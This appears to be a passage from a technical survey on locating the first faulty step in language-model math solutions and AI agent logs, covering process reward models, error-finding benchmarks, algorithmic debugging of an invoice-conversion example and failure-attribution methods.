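The debugger can search this chain by bisection. In the example, it asks whether the first eight steps are all correct (no), then the first four (no), the first two (yes) and the first three (no). These four answers show that step 3 is the first incorrect step.

Bisection works here because once a prefix contains the wrong step, every longer prefix does too. As the prefixes get longer, the verdict therefore changes from "correct" to "incorrect" exactly once, and bisection finds that change.

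Individual claims don't meet this condition. The same search over claims would check steps 8, 12, 14 and 15, find that only step 15 is false, and report it as the faulty step, although it only passed on the error from step 3.

Bisection also saves little work when the judge has to read the steps, because a person who checks the first eight steps one by one already knows which of them is wrong. Bisection is more useful with a test that returns only "pass" or "fail" and takes about the same amount of work for any prefix.

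### Testing a prefix by continuing it

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents OmegaPRM, a method for producing training data for *process reward models*, which score the individual steps of a solution. OmegaPRM gives a prefix of a solution to a language model and samples several continuations. If at least one reaches the known answer, the prefix counts as correct. If none does, OmegaPRM next tests the first half of the prefix.

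With k continuations per test and M steps, bisection needs about k × log₂ M continuations, while testing every prefix needs k × M. For 64 steps and eight continuations per test, that is 8 × 6 = 48 instead of 8 × 64 = 512. Testing prefixes from the start and stopping at the first failure takes only 40 continuations if the error is in step 5, and Zheng and colleagues found that many errors occur in the first few steps.

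Luo and colleagues divided solutions into about 16 pieces, so a search took four tests, or 32 continuations. With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, while testing every step produced 200,000. Bisection probably explains only part of this difference, because OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations and searches the failed ones for their own first errors.

The test can go wrong in two ways. The first is that a strong model can recover from a bad prefix. In the example, it might factor 200,000 again after step 3, notice the mistake and reach 40,000. OmegaPRM would then accept a prefix that contains the error and look for the fault in later steps.

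Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, measured how often models reach the right answer after a wrong step. Four small open models continued their own solutions from just after the first wrong step, on problems they sometimes solved. They reached the right answer in 21.4%, 13.4%, 6.6% and 3.0% of continuations. OmegaPRM accepts a prefix if just one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. If every continuation had an independent 21.4% chance of doing so, OmegaPRM would accept a bad prefix 85% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are much harder to recover from than others.

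The problem may get worse as models get better at reviewing their own work. When Theron added a sentence saying the last step contained an error, the recovery rate of the weakest performer, Phi-4, rose from 3% to 43%. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes a correction for labels that are too favourable because the model reflected on its mistakes.

A weak model can also fail to reach the right answer from a correct prefix. If each continuation has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail about two thirds of the time, and OmegaPRM marks a correct step as wrong. Luo and colleagues reduced both errors by removing questions that were too easy or too hard for the model. The method needs a known answer for comparison, so it cannot check a proof or the solution to an open problem.

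Luo and colleagues nevertheless found that a process reward model trained on OmegaPRM's labels was better at choosing among 64 solutions than one trained on PRM800K. With Gemini Pro, it led to the right answer on 69.4% of test problems, compared with 67.6% for PRM800K. But a model can identify a bad solution without locating the error. *ProcessBench* tests whether a model can locate it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that human labels gave the best results on this test with the least data. Labels from a language model acting as judge came second, and labels from continuations came last despite being the most numerous.

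### How people labelled PRM800K

PRM800K contains about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps included ones that were correct but made no progress, such as step 1 in the example.

For about 5% of the labels, people compared several possible next steps at each point. This was repetitive, so Lightman and colleagues switched to complete solutions and had the labellers stop at the first negative step. Labellers still had to check every step of a correct solution, but could stop checking an incorrect one once they found its first mistake.

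They also chose mostly solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from their best process reward model at the time. Each of these contained at least one error that the model had failed to detect. They retrained the model between the ten rounds of labelling, so the selection continued to target its current errors.

Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one approach. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. That standard allows a fair number of mistaken labels, but the researchers also used further test questions during the work to help them remove labellers whose quality slipped.

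The resulting model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems when given up to 1,860 candidates for each. A model trained only on whether final answers were right did so for 72.4%, and taking the most common answer gave the right one for 69.6%. The two models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment with matched data.

### Finding the first error in ProcessBench

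ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote for problems ranging from primary school to mathematical olympiads. The judge must name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. A step can be wrong because of a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification.

At least three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labelled each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth expert and then a fifth, until three gave the same answer. They discarded solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. The experts hesitated over hard problems even though they only had to find errors, so they received reference solutions.

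Even among the solutions that remained, the first three experts had often disagreed. All three initially agreed on only 47.8% of the incorrect solutions to the hardest problems, which came from a set called Omni-MATH. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases in which it's least clear where a solution goes wrong, and a judge's score on it may overstate how well the judge would do in ordinary use.

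The labels also show that a solution can contain a wrong step without the symptom of a wrong final answer. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% of those to primary school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems contained a wrong step. A debugger that runs only when the final answer is wrong would never examine these solutions. They are another problem for OmegaPRM, which counts a continuation as a success even if it reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

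ProcessBench measures how often a judge finds the exact first error in incorrect solutions and how often it recognizes that correct solutions have no errors. The score is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, so a judge that approves everything gets zero. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained on labels from continuations, scored 31.5.

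Most recently, Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to find errors in the small models' solutions, after first testing it on 200 solutions from ProcessBench. Claude found the first error in 85 of 100 incorrect solutions and judged 97 of 100 correct ones to be error-free, which gives a score of about 91.

That is no better than o1-mini's earlier scores of 93.2 and 88.9 on the two parts of ProcessBench that Theron used. These are the easier parts, and Claude also had the reference solutions. The comparison is rough, with only 200 solutions, but it suggests little room for improvement on these parts. Nine of Claude's 15 misses were off by a single step, so some may reflect disagreement about where an error begins.

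The small models did much worse at noticing their own errors as they wrote. Theron asked them to state their confidence after every step. At the first wrong step, their stated confidence still averaged between 95% and 99.9%, almost the same as in correct solutions.

### Harder problems and full proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 200 solutions that three leading models wrote to recent olympiad problems. Most problems required a proof or another open-ended answer. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps, and rejected unsupported steps as well as false ones.

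GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, compared with 58.0 on ProcessBench, because it approved almost everything. When Pandit and colleagues instead asked for a verdict on every step and took the first step judged wrong as the answer, GPT-5 rose to 75.7 and Gemini to 62.8, but several weaker models got worse.

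Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvancedMathBench* that the first error in a long proof may be a slip in notation, long before the flaw that invalidates the proof. Their experts therefore read all 888 proofs to the end and marked the first *fatal* error separately from errors that a small correction would fix. The proofs cover university and doctoral mathematics, and a model had to say whether each was valid and explain why.

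| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Even the best models rejected invalid proofs with a sound explanation only a little over half the time. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an automatic judge gave inconsistent verdicts, so these figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary proofs.

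GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as an error. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs. Of these, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument, and 25 had structural flaws, such as an unfinished argument. A judge that checks every written step can still fail to notice that part of the proof is missing.

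Judging a solution several times may help, depending on how the answers are combined. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over as many as 16 quick judgements from a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, and found no meaningful improvement. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score for judging individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Kong and colleagues had more success with a rule that accepts a proof only if it passes all eight judgements. With this rule, the judge they had trained rejected 85% of invalid proofs, up from 77%, and accepted 79.4% of valid ones, down from 81.4%. The rule can catch an error that most of the judgements miss, because a single rejection is enough.

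Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, because models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weak evidence, since a judge that approved every step would already match the share written correctly. Kong and colleagues found that models that wrote better proofs were generally better at rejecting invalid ones, but GPT-5.5 overlooked structural flaws that it rarely produced in its own proofs.

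Newer benchmarks extend the task beyond mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and logic. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the step where an error began from later steps where it becomes visible. It includes a test on 450 pieces of medical reasoning, half of which contain an error inserted at a known position. Knowing the position avoids the disagreements among experts that arose with ProcessBench, but Pandit and colleagues caution that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make.

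## Turning an agent's action log into a tree of subresults

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or a calculator, and using the results to decide what to do next. Its log, or *trajectory*, lists its messages, tool calls and their results in order. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the trajectory as the counterpart of a program's execution trace. But algorithmic debugging also requires knowing which subresults each result relied on, and a list shows only the order of events.

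Suppose a company asks an agent to total three invoices in euros, converting each at the exchange rate for its own date. The log looks like this:

```
1  read_invoice(A)            400 EUR, dated 3 March
2  read_invoice(B)            500 USD, dated 5 March
3  read_invoice(C)            1,000 USD, dated 12 March
4  get_rate(USD, 5 March)     0.92
5  multiply(500, 0.92)        460
6  get_rate(USD, 5 March)     0.92
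7  multiply(1000, 0.92)       920
8  add(400, 460, 920)         1,780
9  answer                     "The total is 1,780 euros."
```

A dollar was worth 0.90 euros on 12 March, so invoice C should come to 900 euros and the total to 1,760. At step 6, the agent looked up the rate for invoice B's date instead of invoice C's.

### What can serve as a node

A node needs inputs and a result that somebody can judge. A tool call has both, but many logs store the request and the reply as separate entries, which have to be paired. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) merges each call with the first later result that doesn't already belong to another call. This can pair a call with the wrong result if the agent makes several calls at once and the results come back in a different order. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model work out the pairing rule from the log's format,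 and an ordinary program then applies it.

A tree built only from tool calls would not locate the mistake here, because every tool worked correctly. The rate on 5 March was 0.92, and 1,000 × 0.92 is 920. The tree would have one root for the task and eight valid tool calls beneath it. The debugger would report the root, so the user would learn only that the agent made a mistake somewhere.

To narrow this down, the tree needs nodes of intermediate size, such as "convert invoice C to euros". If the agent delegates that subtask to another agent, the instruction and the reply supply the node's input and result. If it works from a written plan, each item can be a node. Otherwise, somebody has to reconstruct the subtasks from the log. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this. The model is given worked solutions to similar tasks, proposes a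 list of subtasks, and revises any that don't match what the agents did.

How a method divides the log affects how precisely it can locate a fault. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) divides it into consecutive stretches. The invoice log would probably become "read the invoices", "convert the amounts" and "add them up". The work on invoice C is spread over steps 3, 6 and 7, with part of invoice B's conversion in between, so no consecutive stretch contains all of the work on C and nothing else.

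### Where the links come from

Many developers record their agents with tracing tools, which store each operation as a *span*. A span can contain other spans, so a trace already has the shape of a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a standard still in development, defines spans for calling an agent and for running a tool. An example in Scale AI's documentation creates a span with an input, an output and its parent's identifier, which is nearly everything a node in the tree requires. When one agent delegates work to another, Honeycomb advises that the calling agent record the call and the called agent record its own spans beneath it.

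Nested spans reflect how the developer organised the software. If an agent handles the whole task in a single loop, its tool calls may all appear side by side under one parent. The developer would have to open a separate span for each invoice to get a more useful tree.

The alternative is to link each result to the earlier results it used. *GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) does this while the agents are running. Each output gets an identifier, and the agents state which earlier outputs they are using. Only outputs that a later step uses become nodes, so there are about half as many nodes as steps. The graph will be wrong if an agent leaves out a source or names the wrong one.

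Other methods infer the links afterwards. Deng and colleagues start with links that follow from the log's format, such as those between an instruction and the work it led to. A language model then adds links wherever a later step uses earlier content. In their example, agents wrongly answer a question about how many films appear in two rankings. One agent retrieves a ranking at step 12, another compares the two at step 16, and step 19 gives the answer as five instead of six. The retrieved ranking is correct and has *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the comparison leaves that film out. Step 16 is the buggy node because step 12 is correct and step 19 only repeats the wrong count. Human annotators had also chosen step 16.

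A step in the log may not use the result of the step before it, so Liao and colleagues do not treat adjacency as evidence of dependence. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) does link consecutive actions by the same agent, and these links make up 61% of the total across 550 artificial failures. Messages between agents account for 27%, and data passed from one action to another for only 12%. A search that follows all these links will visit many steps that had no influence on the result.

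The type of link also determines what to ask the oracle. In a tree of nested calls, `multiply(1000, 0.92) = 920` is valid because it is right for its inputs. In a graph of data dependences, as with the claims in a written solution, the oracle has to judge whether the result is what the task required, so 920 is wrong. If the oracle were asked the nested-call question about a dependence graph, the agent's final answer would count as valid because it correctly repeats the sum it received, and the search would have no invalid node to start from.

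### Debugging the invoice run

With one node for each invoice, the tree looks like this:

```
total of A, B and C in euros = 1,780               invalid
├─ invoice A in euros = 400                        valid
│  └─ read_invoice(A) = 400 EUR, 3 March           valid
├─ invoice B in euros = 460                        valid
│  ├─ read_invoice(B) = 500 USD, 5 March           valid
│  ├─ get_rate(USD, 5 March) = 0.92                valid
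│  └─ multiply(500, 0.92) = 460                    valid
├─ invoice C in euros = 920                        invalid: the buggy node
│  ├─ read_invoice(C) = 1,000 USD, 12 March        valid
│  ├─ get_rate(USD, 5 March) = 0.92                valid
│  └─ multiply(1000, 0.92) = 920                   valid
└─ add(400, 460, 920) = 1,780                      valid
```

Divide-and-query takes five questions:

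1. Does invoice B come to 460 euros? Yes. Eight of the twelve nodes remain.
2. Does invoice C come to 920 euros? No, it comes to 900. The debugger keeps this node and the three beneath it.
3. Is invoice C for 1,000 dollars and dated 12 March? Yes.
4. Was the rate on 5 March 0.92? Yes.
5. Is 1,000 × 0.92 equal to 920? Yes.

The last three questions only check the tools. If the user has marked the tools as trusted, the first two questions are enough. The debugger then reports the conversion of invoice C, in which the agent combined correct information wrongly. An oracle could also call the rate lookup inadmissible, since the agent should not have requested that date for this invoice, but the debugger would still report the conversion.

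The wrong answer at step 9 can be traced back through the dependence graph to the sum at step 8, the 920 at step 7 and the rate at step 6, all of which are also wrong. Step 6 relied on the invoice dates, which are correct, so it is the buggy node.

### When the agent corrects its own mistake

Now suppose the agent notices after step 8 that it used the wrong date. It looks up the right rate, repeats the conversion and the sum, and answers 1,760. This answer is correct, so there is no symptom and no reason to start a debugging session, although the log still contains a wrong conversion.

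The wrong conversion causes trouble if the agent makes another mistake. Suppose it leaves out invoice A when it repeats the sum:

```
 9  get_rate(USD, 12 March)    0.90
10  multiply(1000, 0.90)       900
11  add(460, 900)              1,360
12  answer                     "The total is 1,360 euros."
```

If the second conversion gets its own node, the upper part of the tree is:

```
total of A, B and C in euros = 1,360         invalid
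├─ invoice A in euros = 400                  valid
├─ invoice B in euros = 460                  valid
├─ invoice C in euros = 920                  invalid
├─ add(400, 460, 920) = 1,780                valid
├─ invoice C in euros, again = 900           valid
└─ add(460, 900) = 1,360                     valid
```

The debugger will report the conversion to 920 because it is the only buggy node in the tree, even though the final answer didn't use that number. The agent dropped invoice A while working on the task as a whole, so the fault lies in the root, but a root with an invalid child can't be a buggy node. The proof still holds, since the reported node is faulty, but correcting that number would not change the answer. Ordinary programs can also compute a wrong value and never use it, but this is routine for an agent that checks its own work.

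Putting both conversions under one node with the result 900 would solve the problem, because that node would be valid. The dependence graph also solves it. The final answer used the sum from step 11, which was computed from the 460 and the 900. Those two inputs are correct, but the sum is not the total of the three invoices, so step 11 is the buggy node.

Several recent methods try to exclude corrected mistakes. Jiang and colleagues label such a step a "recovered error". *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels the links between suspect steps, for example to show that one step corrects another or that nothing later used a step's result. It then drops suspect steps whose effects never reached the final output. Wang and colleagues assign no responsibility for an error if a later step returns the work to an acceptable state.

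### Where agents differ from programs

A correction in the log may come too late to prevent effects outside it. Agents can send emails and complete financial transactions, according to OpenTelemetry's description of them. If the agent had emailed the total of 1,780 to a client before noticing its mistake, a correct final answer would not undo the email. The node would have to include the email, just as it would include a change to a shared variable.

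The log may also omit inputs from the outside world. To build the Who&When dataset, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), people had to find the faulty steps in agents' logs. If an agent had failed to find something on the web, they had to visit the websites themselves to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it, and a website may have changed by then.

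Even when the log is complete, it can be unclear what a step's input was. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, write an agent's action at step t as

aₜ = π(sₜ, Hₜ, Q)

where π is the agent's way of choosing actions, sₜ is the current state, Q is the task and Hₜ is some part of the earlier history. In a system where agents debate, Hₜ may contain everything they all wrote in the previous round. An agent that tests software may see only the latest code. At step 6 of the invoice run, the input included the task, all three invoices and the earlier rate lookup. A node that shows only `get_rate(USD, 5 March) = 0.92` hides the information that made the date wrong. OpenTelemetry's standard makes recording the chat history and the system's instructions optional, so a trace may lack exactly what the oracle needs.

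An agent may do something different if it runs again, so its developer has to build the tree from a recording of the original run, not from a rerun. Some models accept a *seed*, a number that controls their random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry, requests with the same seed are only "more likely" to return the same result. Randomness also makes a repair harder to confirm. If the agent already chose the right date nine times out of ten, one successful run after a change to its instructions is weak evidence that the change helped.

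Many steps have no single correct result. An agent looking for a restaurant can use any of several search terms and open the websites in any order. Drabent's specification of the results a program *may* return would allow for this, but nobody has written one for each step an agent might take. Wang and colleagues have a language model write a substitute specification for each subtask, giving its goal, its preconditions, the evidence to check and the criteria for accepting the result. The model sees the remaining part of the log while writing this, which could lead it to accept the agent's misunderstanding. Rafi and colleagues avoid this by describing the expected work before looking at the intermediate steps. They point out that the steps after an early mistake can still be consistent with one another.

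When results can be more or less acceptable, a step can also be more or less at fault. In one of Wang's artificial failures, an agent used a poor search query and then filtered the results too strictly. Both steps contributed to the failure, and it may be arbitrary to pick one as the faulty step.

A run can also fail because the agent didn't do something. Jiang and colleagues allow for a "missing action" as the cause, which has no line in the log. A tree can represent this more naturally than a list. If the agent had never read invoice A, the node for the total would have only valid children and a wrong result, so it would be the buggy node. Loops are harder to represent. Liao and colleagues describe agents that keep repeating an action without getting closer to their goal, so that no individual step produces the failure. They select the earliest step that started the loop or kept it going.

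Finally, a buggy node in a program points to a piece of code, but an agent may have no such code. The same model chose the date at step 6 and every other action in the run. The model could have made a mistake, its instructions could have omitted dates, or the description of the rate tool could have been misleading. Each cause would need a different fix, and the log may be consistent with all three.

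With several agents, it may also be unclear which one was at fault. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the task was to find a place within a five-minute walk. One agent assigned the work, another searched the web, and the result violated the requirement. If the instruction included the five-minute limit, the searching agent's node is invalid. If the instruction left it out, that node is valid for the input it received, and the fault is in the assigning agent's node. But if the searching agent could also read the original task, the answer again depends on whether that task counts as part of its input.

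### Buggy nodes and decisive errors

Research on agents mostly uses a different definition of the fault. For a buggy node, let V(v) be 1 if node v is valid and 0 if it is invalid. Then

v is buggy if V(v) = 0 and V(c) = 1 for every child c of v.

This depends only on the node and its children. The *decisive error*, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced with Who&When, depends on how the run would have ended. *AgenTracer* formalizes it as follows. Let Ω(τ) be 1 if a trajectory τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let R(τ, t, a′ₜ) be the trajectory that results from replacing the action at step t with a correct action a′ₜ and letting the run continue from there. The decisive error in a failed trajectory is the step

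t* = min { t : Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(R(τ, t, a′ₜ)) = 1 },

the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success. (The formula printed in *AgenTracer* swaps the 0 and the 1, which contradicts its own definition of Ω.)

Both definitions lead to step 6 in the original invoice run, but they give different answers for the run in which the agent corrects the rate and then forgets invoice A. In that run, the buggy node in the dependence graph is step 11, the sum with a missing invoice. Correcting either step 6 or step 11 would have made the run succeed, so the decisive error is step 6, the earlier of the two. With the right rate from the start, the sum at step 8 would have been 1,760 and the agent would have had no reason to repeat it. Wang and colleagues also define the fault as the earliest decisive error, but their rule about corrected mistakes would exclude step 6.

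*GraphTracer* uses a definition between the two. Zhang and colleagues correct the information at one node and then update only the nodes that depend on it. The final answer didn't depend on the conversion to 920, so correcting step 6 would leave the answer unchanged, and step 11 would be the root cause.

The buggy node is more useful for repair because it marks a situation in which the agent had everything it needed and still got the wrong result. A developer can recreate that situation and test whether a change helps. Fixing only the choice of date would make this task succeed, but the agent might still drop an invoice the next time it revised a sum.

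The decisive error is better suited to assigning blame because, by definition, the failure would not have happened without it. A buggy node need not meet this condition, as the unused conversion to 920 shows. But choosing the earliest step is a convention, and it can be harsh. If one agent had looked up the rate and another had repeated the sum, then under the formula the blame would fall on the first, although its mistake had already been corrected.

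The result also depends on what happens after the correction. In *AgenTracer*, the agents continue on their own from the corrected step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) specifies that they keep the same way of choosing actions. Zhang, Yin and colleagues instead adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", which also removes any later mistakes. Suppose the agent in the original run had also miscalculated invoice B as 450 euros, and would do so again. If it continued on its own, correcting either mistake would still leave the total wrong, so neither would be decisive. If somebody also corrected the later steps, the miscalculation would be decisive because it came first. An algorithmic debugger would find one mistake in the first session and the other in a second.

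In such cases, Rafi and colleagues look for the smallest set of steps that, if corrected together, would produce the right answer. Here the set contains both mistakes. They acknowledge that this may not work well when many interacting errors cause a failure.

Chance can change the answer too. If the agent usually chooses the right date, it will probably succeed when it runs again from step 1, even if nobody changes anything. Step 1 could then satisfy the formula, taken literally, even though the agent read an invoice correctly there. *ReCast* (2026) considers only the model's own actions as candidates and requires the replacement to be feasible, but neither condition rules this out. Deng and colleagues rule it out by requiring the step itself to be erroneous, so somebody must still judge whether it was.

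## Language models as judges of agent steps

Most experiments with agent logs ask a language model to name the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made a failed run succeed. The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 set of 184 failed runs in which people labelled the agent and the step at fault. Automatically assembled teams of agents produced 126 of the logs, and Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, produced the other 58. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* that the first group averages 8.7 steps and the second 52. The two groups are called "short logs" and "long logs" below.

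### Three ways of asking

Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who built Who&When, tried three ways of putting the question:

- *All at once:* the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step:* the model reads one more step at a time and says whether the decisive error is there. The search stops at the first "yes".
- *Binary search:* the model reads the log and says which half contains the error, then does the same with that half until one step is left.

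Liao and colleagues list the results as percentages for a model that isn't given the right answer to the task. For each method, they report the higher of the published figure and their own reproduction with GPT-4o.

| Method | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
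| Step by step | 28.3 | 17.8 | 34.3 | 6.9 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On the short logs, all three methods found the faulty step less often than the baseline for random guessing. That baseline looks too high, though, since a guess among 8.7 steps should succeed about one time in eight. Naming the agent at fault is easier because a log involves only a few agents, and reading the whole log at once works best for this task.

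The wording of the question explains part of the poor results. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, numbered the steps in the log and reminded the model of the guidance that the human labellers had followed. With these two changes, GPT-4o found the step in 24% of the long logs instead of 6%. (It read each log all at once and knew the right answer to the task.)

The methods also differ in how much text the model has to process. Binary search reads the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, which adds up to about two full readings. The step-by-step method rereads everything so far at each step. In a log of 52 steps with the error at step 16, it reads 2.6 times the length of the log if the model stops at the error, and 26 times if it never stops. Running time does not depend only on the amount of text read. With the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues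 measured 2.1 seconds per long log for the all-at-once method, 3.6 for step-by-step and 0.4 for binary search. Binary search was fastest probably because naming a half takes a much shorter answer than explaining a verdict.

### Why this binary search is not Shapiro's method

The binary search resembles divide-and-query but uses a different question. At step 6 of 9 in the invoice run, the agent used the exchange rate for the wrong date. In the Who&When search, the model would have to judge whether the error is in the first half of the log or the second. To answer, it has to work out which step went wrong, which is the whole task. With Shapiro's debugger, the question would be whether invoice C comes to 920 euros. Anyone with the invoice and a table of exchange rates can answer that without reading the rest of the log.

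Bisection is sound here because a single decisive error must be in one half of the log or the other, but it doesn't make the questions easier. A short log takes three or four questions, and a typical long log takes about five. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, the scores in the table would correspond to an accuracy of just under 60% per question, compared with 50% for random guessing.

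When an oracle correctly rejects a subresult, there must be a buggy node at or beneath it, so the search can safely discard the rest of the tree. There is no such guarantee when a model picks half of a log, so that search may discard the half that contains the fault.

### Training a model on corrected runs

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang and colleagues trained a model for this task on automatically generated labels. They took failed runs from six agent systems and went through each one from the start. At every step, a second model that knew the right answer proposed a small correction, and the agents continued from there. The label was the first step whose correction led to success. They also damaged randomly chosen steps in successful runs, and labelled the damaged step if the run then failed. They used the resulting logs, more than 2,000 in total, to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with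 rewards for naming the right agent and step.

The trained model finds the step in 37.3% of the short logs and 20.7% of the long ones. Without the training, Qwen3-8B finds it in 5.6% and 3.5%, according to figures that Rafi and colleagues reprint. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model without this training, did about as well as the trained model, with 38.8% and 18.9%. Zhang and colleagues also fed the diagnoses back to existing agent systems, whose performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%.

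### Following an error through the log

Other methods leave the model as it is and organise the log for it. Rafi and colleagues' method, FALAT, summarises the log at three levels of detail so the model can pick out a suspicious stretch before looking at single steps. FALAT then uses the labelled links between steps to rule out some suspects, and the model examines the three strongest that remain. Finally, the model compares its choice with the two steps on either side, arguing for and against each.

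FALAT's best results are 46.0% on the short logs, with the model MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1% on the long ones, with DeepSeek V3.2. Rafi and colleagues also ran Wang and colleagues' causal-graph method with the same models, and it reached 37.3% and 10.3%. (Their text gives the second figure as 17.0%, which their table lists under a different model.) These scores count only exact matches with the labeled step. If answers within five steps of the label also count, FALAT's score on the long logs rises to about 50%.

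Rafi and colleagues then tested the method on GPT-5.4-Mini with parts removed. Without the three-level summary, accuracy fell by 10.3 points on the short logs and 5.0 on the long ones. Without the labelled links, it fell by 4.7 and 3.4 points. The links, the part of the method most like a computation tree, helped less than the summary did.

Liao and colleagues search separately for errors that spread and for loops. Each search can propose up to two suspect steps, and the model chooses among them. With GPT-4o, this method finds the faulty step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the long ones. Leaving out the search for loops lowers accuracy by 17 points on the short logs but by less than two on the long ones. The method did worse with three newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which found the step in 40.5% of the short logs and 24.6% of the long ones, possibly because Liao and colleagues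 had developed their instructions with GPT-4o.

They report a lead of 4.4 and 3.5 points over the best earlier method, but the 3.5 points amount to only two of the 58 long logs. Their table also compares methods that used different models. It lists FALAT's result with DeepSeek V3.2, which found the step in 38.0% of the short logs, but omits its 46.0% with MiniMax 2.5. It lists the causal-graph method at 29.3% on the long logs, nearly three times what Rafi and colleagues got from it with DeepSeek V3.2. These differences between runs of the same method are much larger than the claimed improvements.

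### Learning from failures without step labels

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, SOAP, doesn't ask the model anything. An open model reads the log, and SOAP records the internal vector that the model computes for each step. It does the same for a collection of other failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step. Most steps are unremarkable even in a failed run, so the main directions in which these vectors vary describe ordinary steps. SOAP selects a band of these directions and gives step i the score

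S(i) = 1 / q(i),

where q(i) is the average squared projection of the step's vector onto them. A step that has little in common with the ordinary ones gets a high score.

The most suspicious step is often a late one that merely suffers from an earlier mistake, such as the last of several failed attempts to recover from a wrong click. SOAP therefore passes suspicion back. It uses the model's attention weights to estimate how much each later step drew on step i, and computes B(i), the average score of those later steps weighted by these estimates. The final score is

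S(i) + γB(i),

with γ between 0 and 1. This second stage raised accuracy on the short logs from 39.2% to 47.6%, though on the long ones only from 33.3% to 34.5%.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran SOAP and several older methods with the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same half of the logs. They added logs from TraceElephant, a newer benchmark. ErrorProbe, one of the older methods, uses one model to analyse the log and another to verify the analysis. The figures are percentages of logs in which the method identified the right step.

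| Method | Who&When, short | Who&When, long | TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Seconds per log, short and long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.5 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 and 2.1 |
| Step by step | 10.6 | 16.1 | 14.7 | 10.9 | 2.0 and 3.6 |
| Binary search | 2.6 | 13.8 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Causal graph | 28.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 23.9 and 23.5 |
| ErrorProbe | 39.7 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 5.9 and 6.5 |
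| SOAP | 47.6 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 23.2 | 0.4 and 0.8 |

These figures are not comparable with those of Rafi or Liao and colleagues, who used other models and all 184 logs. In the table, binary search does far worse than guessing on the short logs, so the model must have been systematically biased towards the wrong half.

SOAP's lead is large, but the method relies on labels more than its description suggests. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used the human labels on a fifth of the logs to choose the directions, the model's layers and γ, while the older methods kept their developers' recommended settings. The choice of directions matters a great deal, since on the short logs the selected band gives 39.2% before suspicion is passed back and all 20 computed directions give 12.2%. A stronger judge narrows the gap, and with GPT-4o, ErrorProbe overtook SOAP on the Magentic-One logs in TraceElephant, 28.3%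 to 23.2%.

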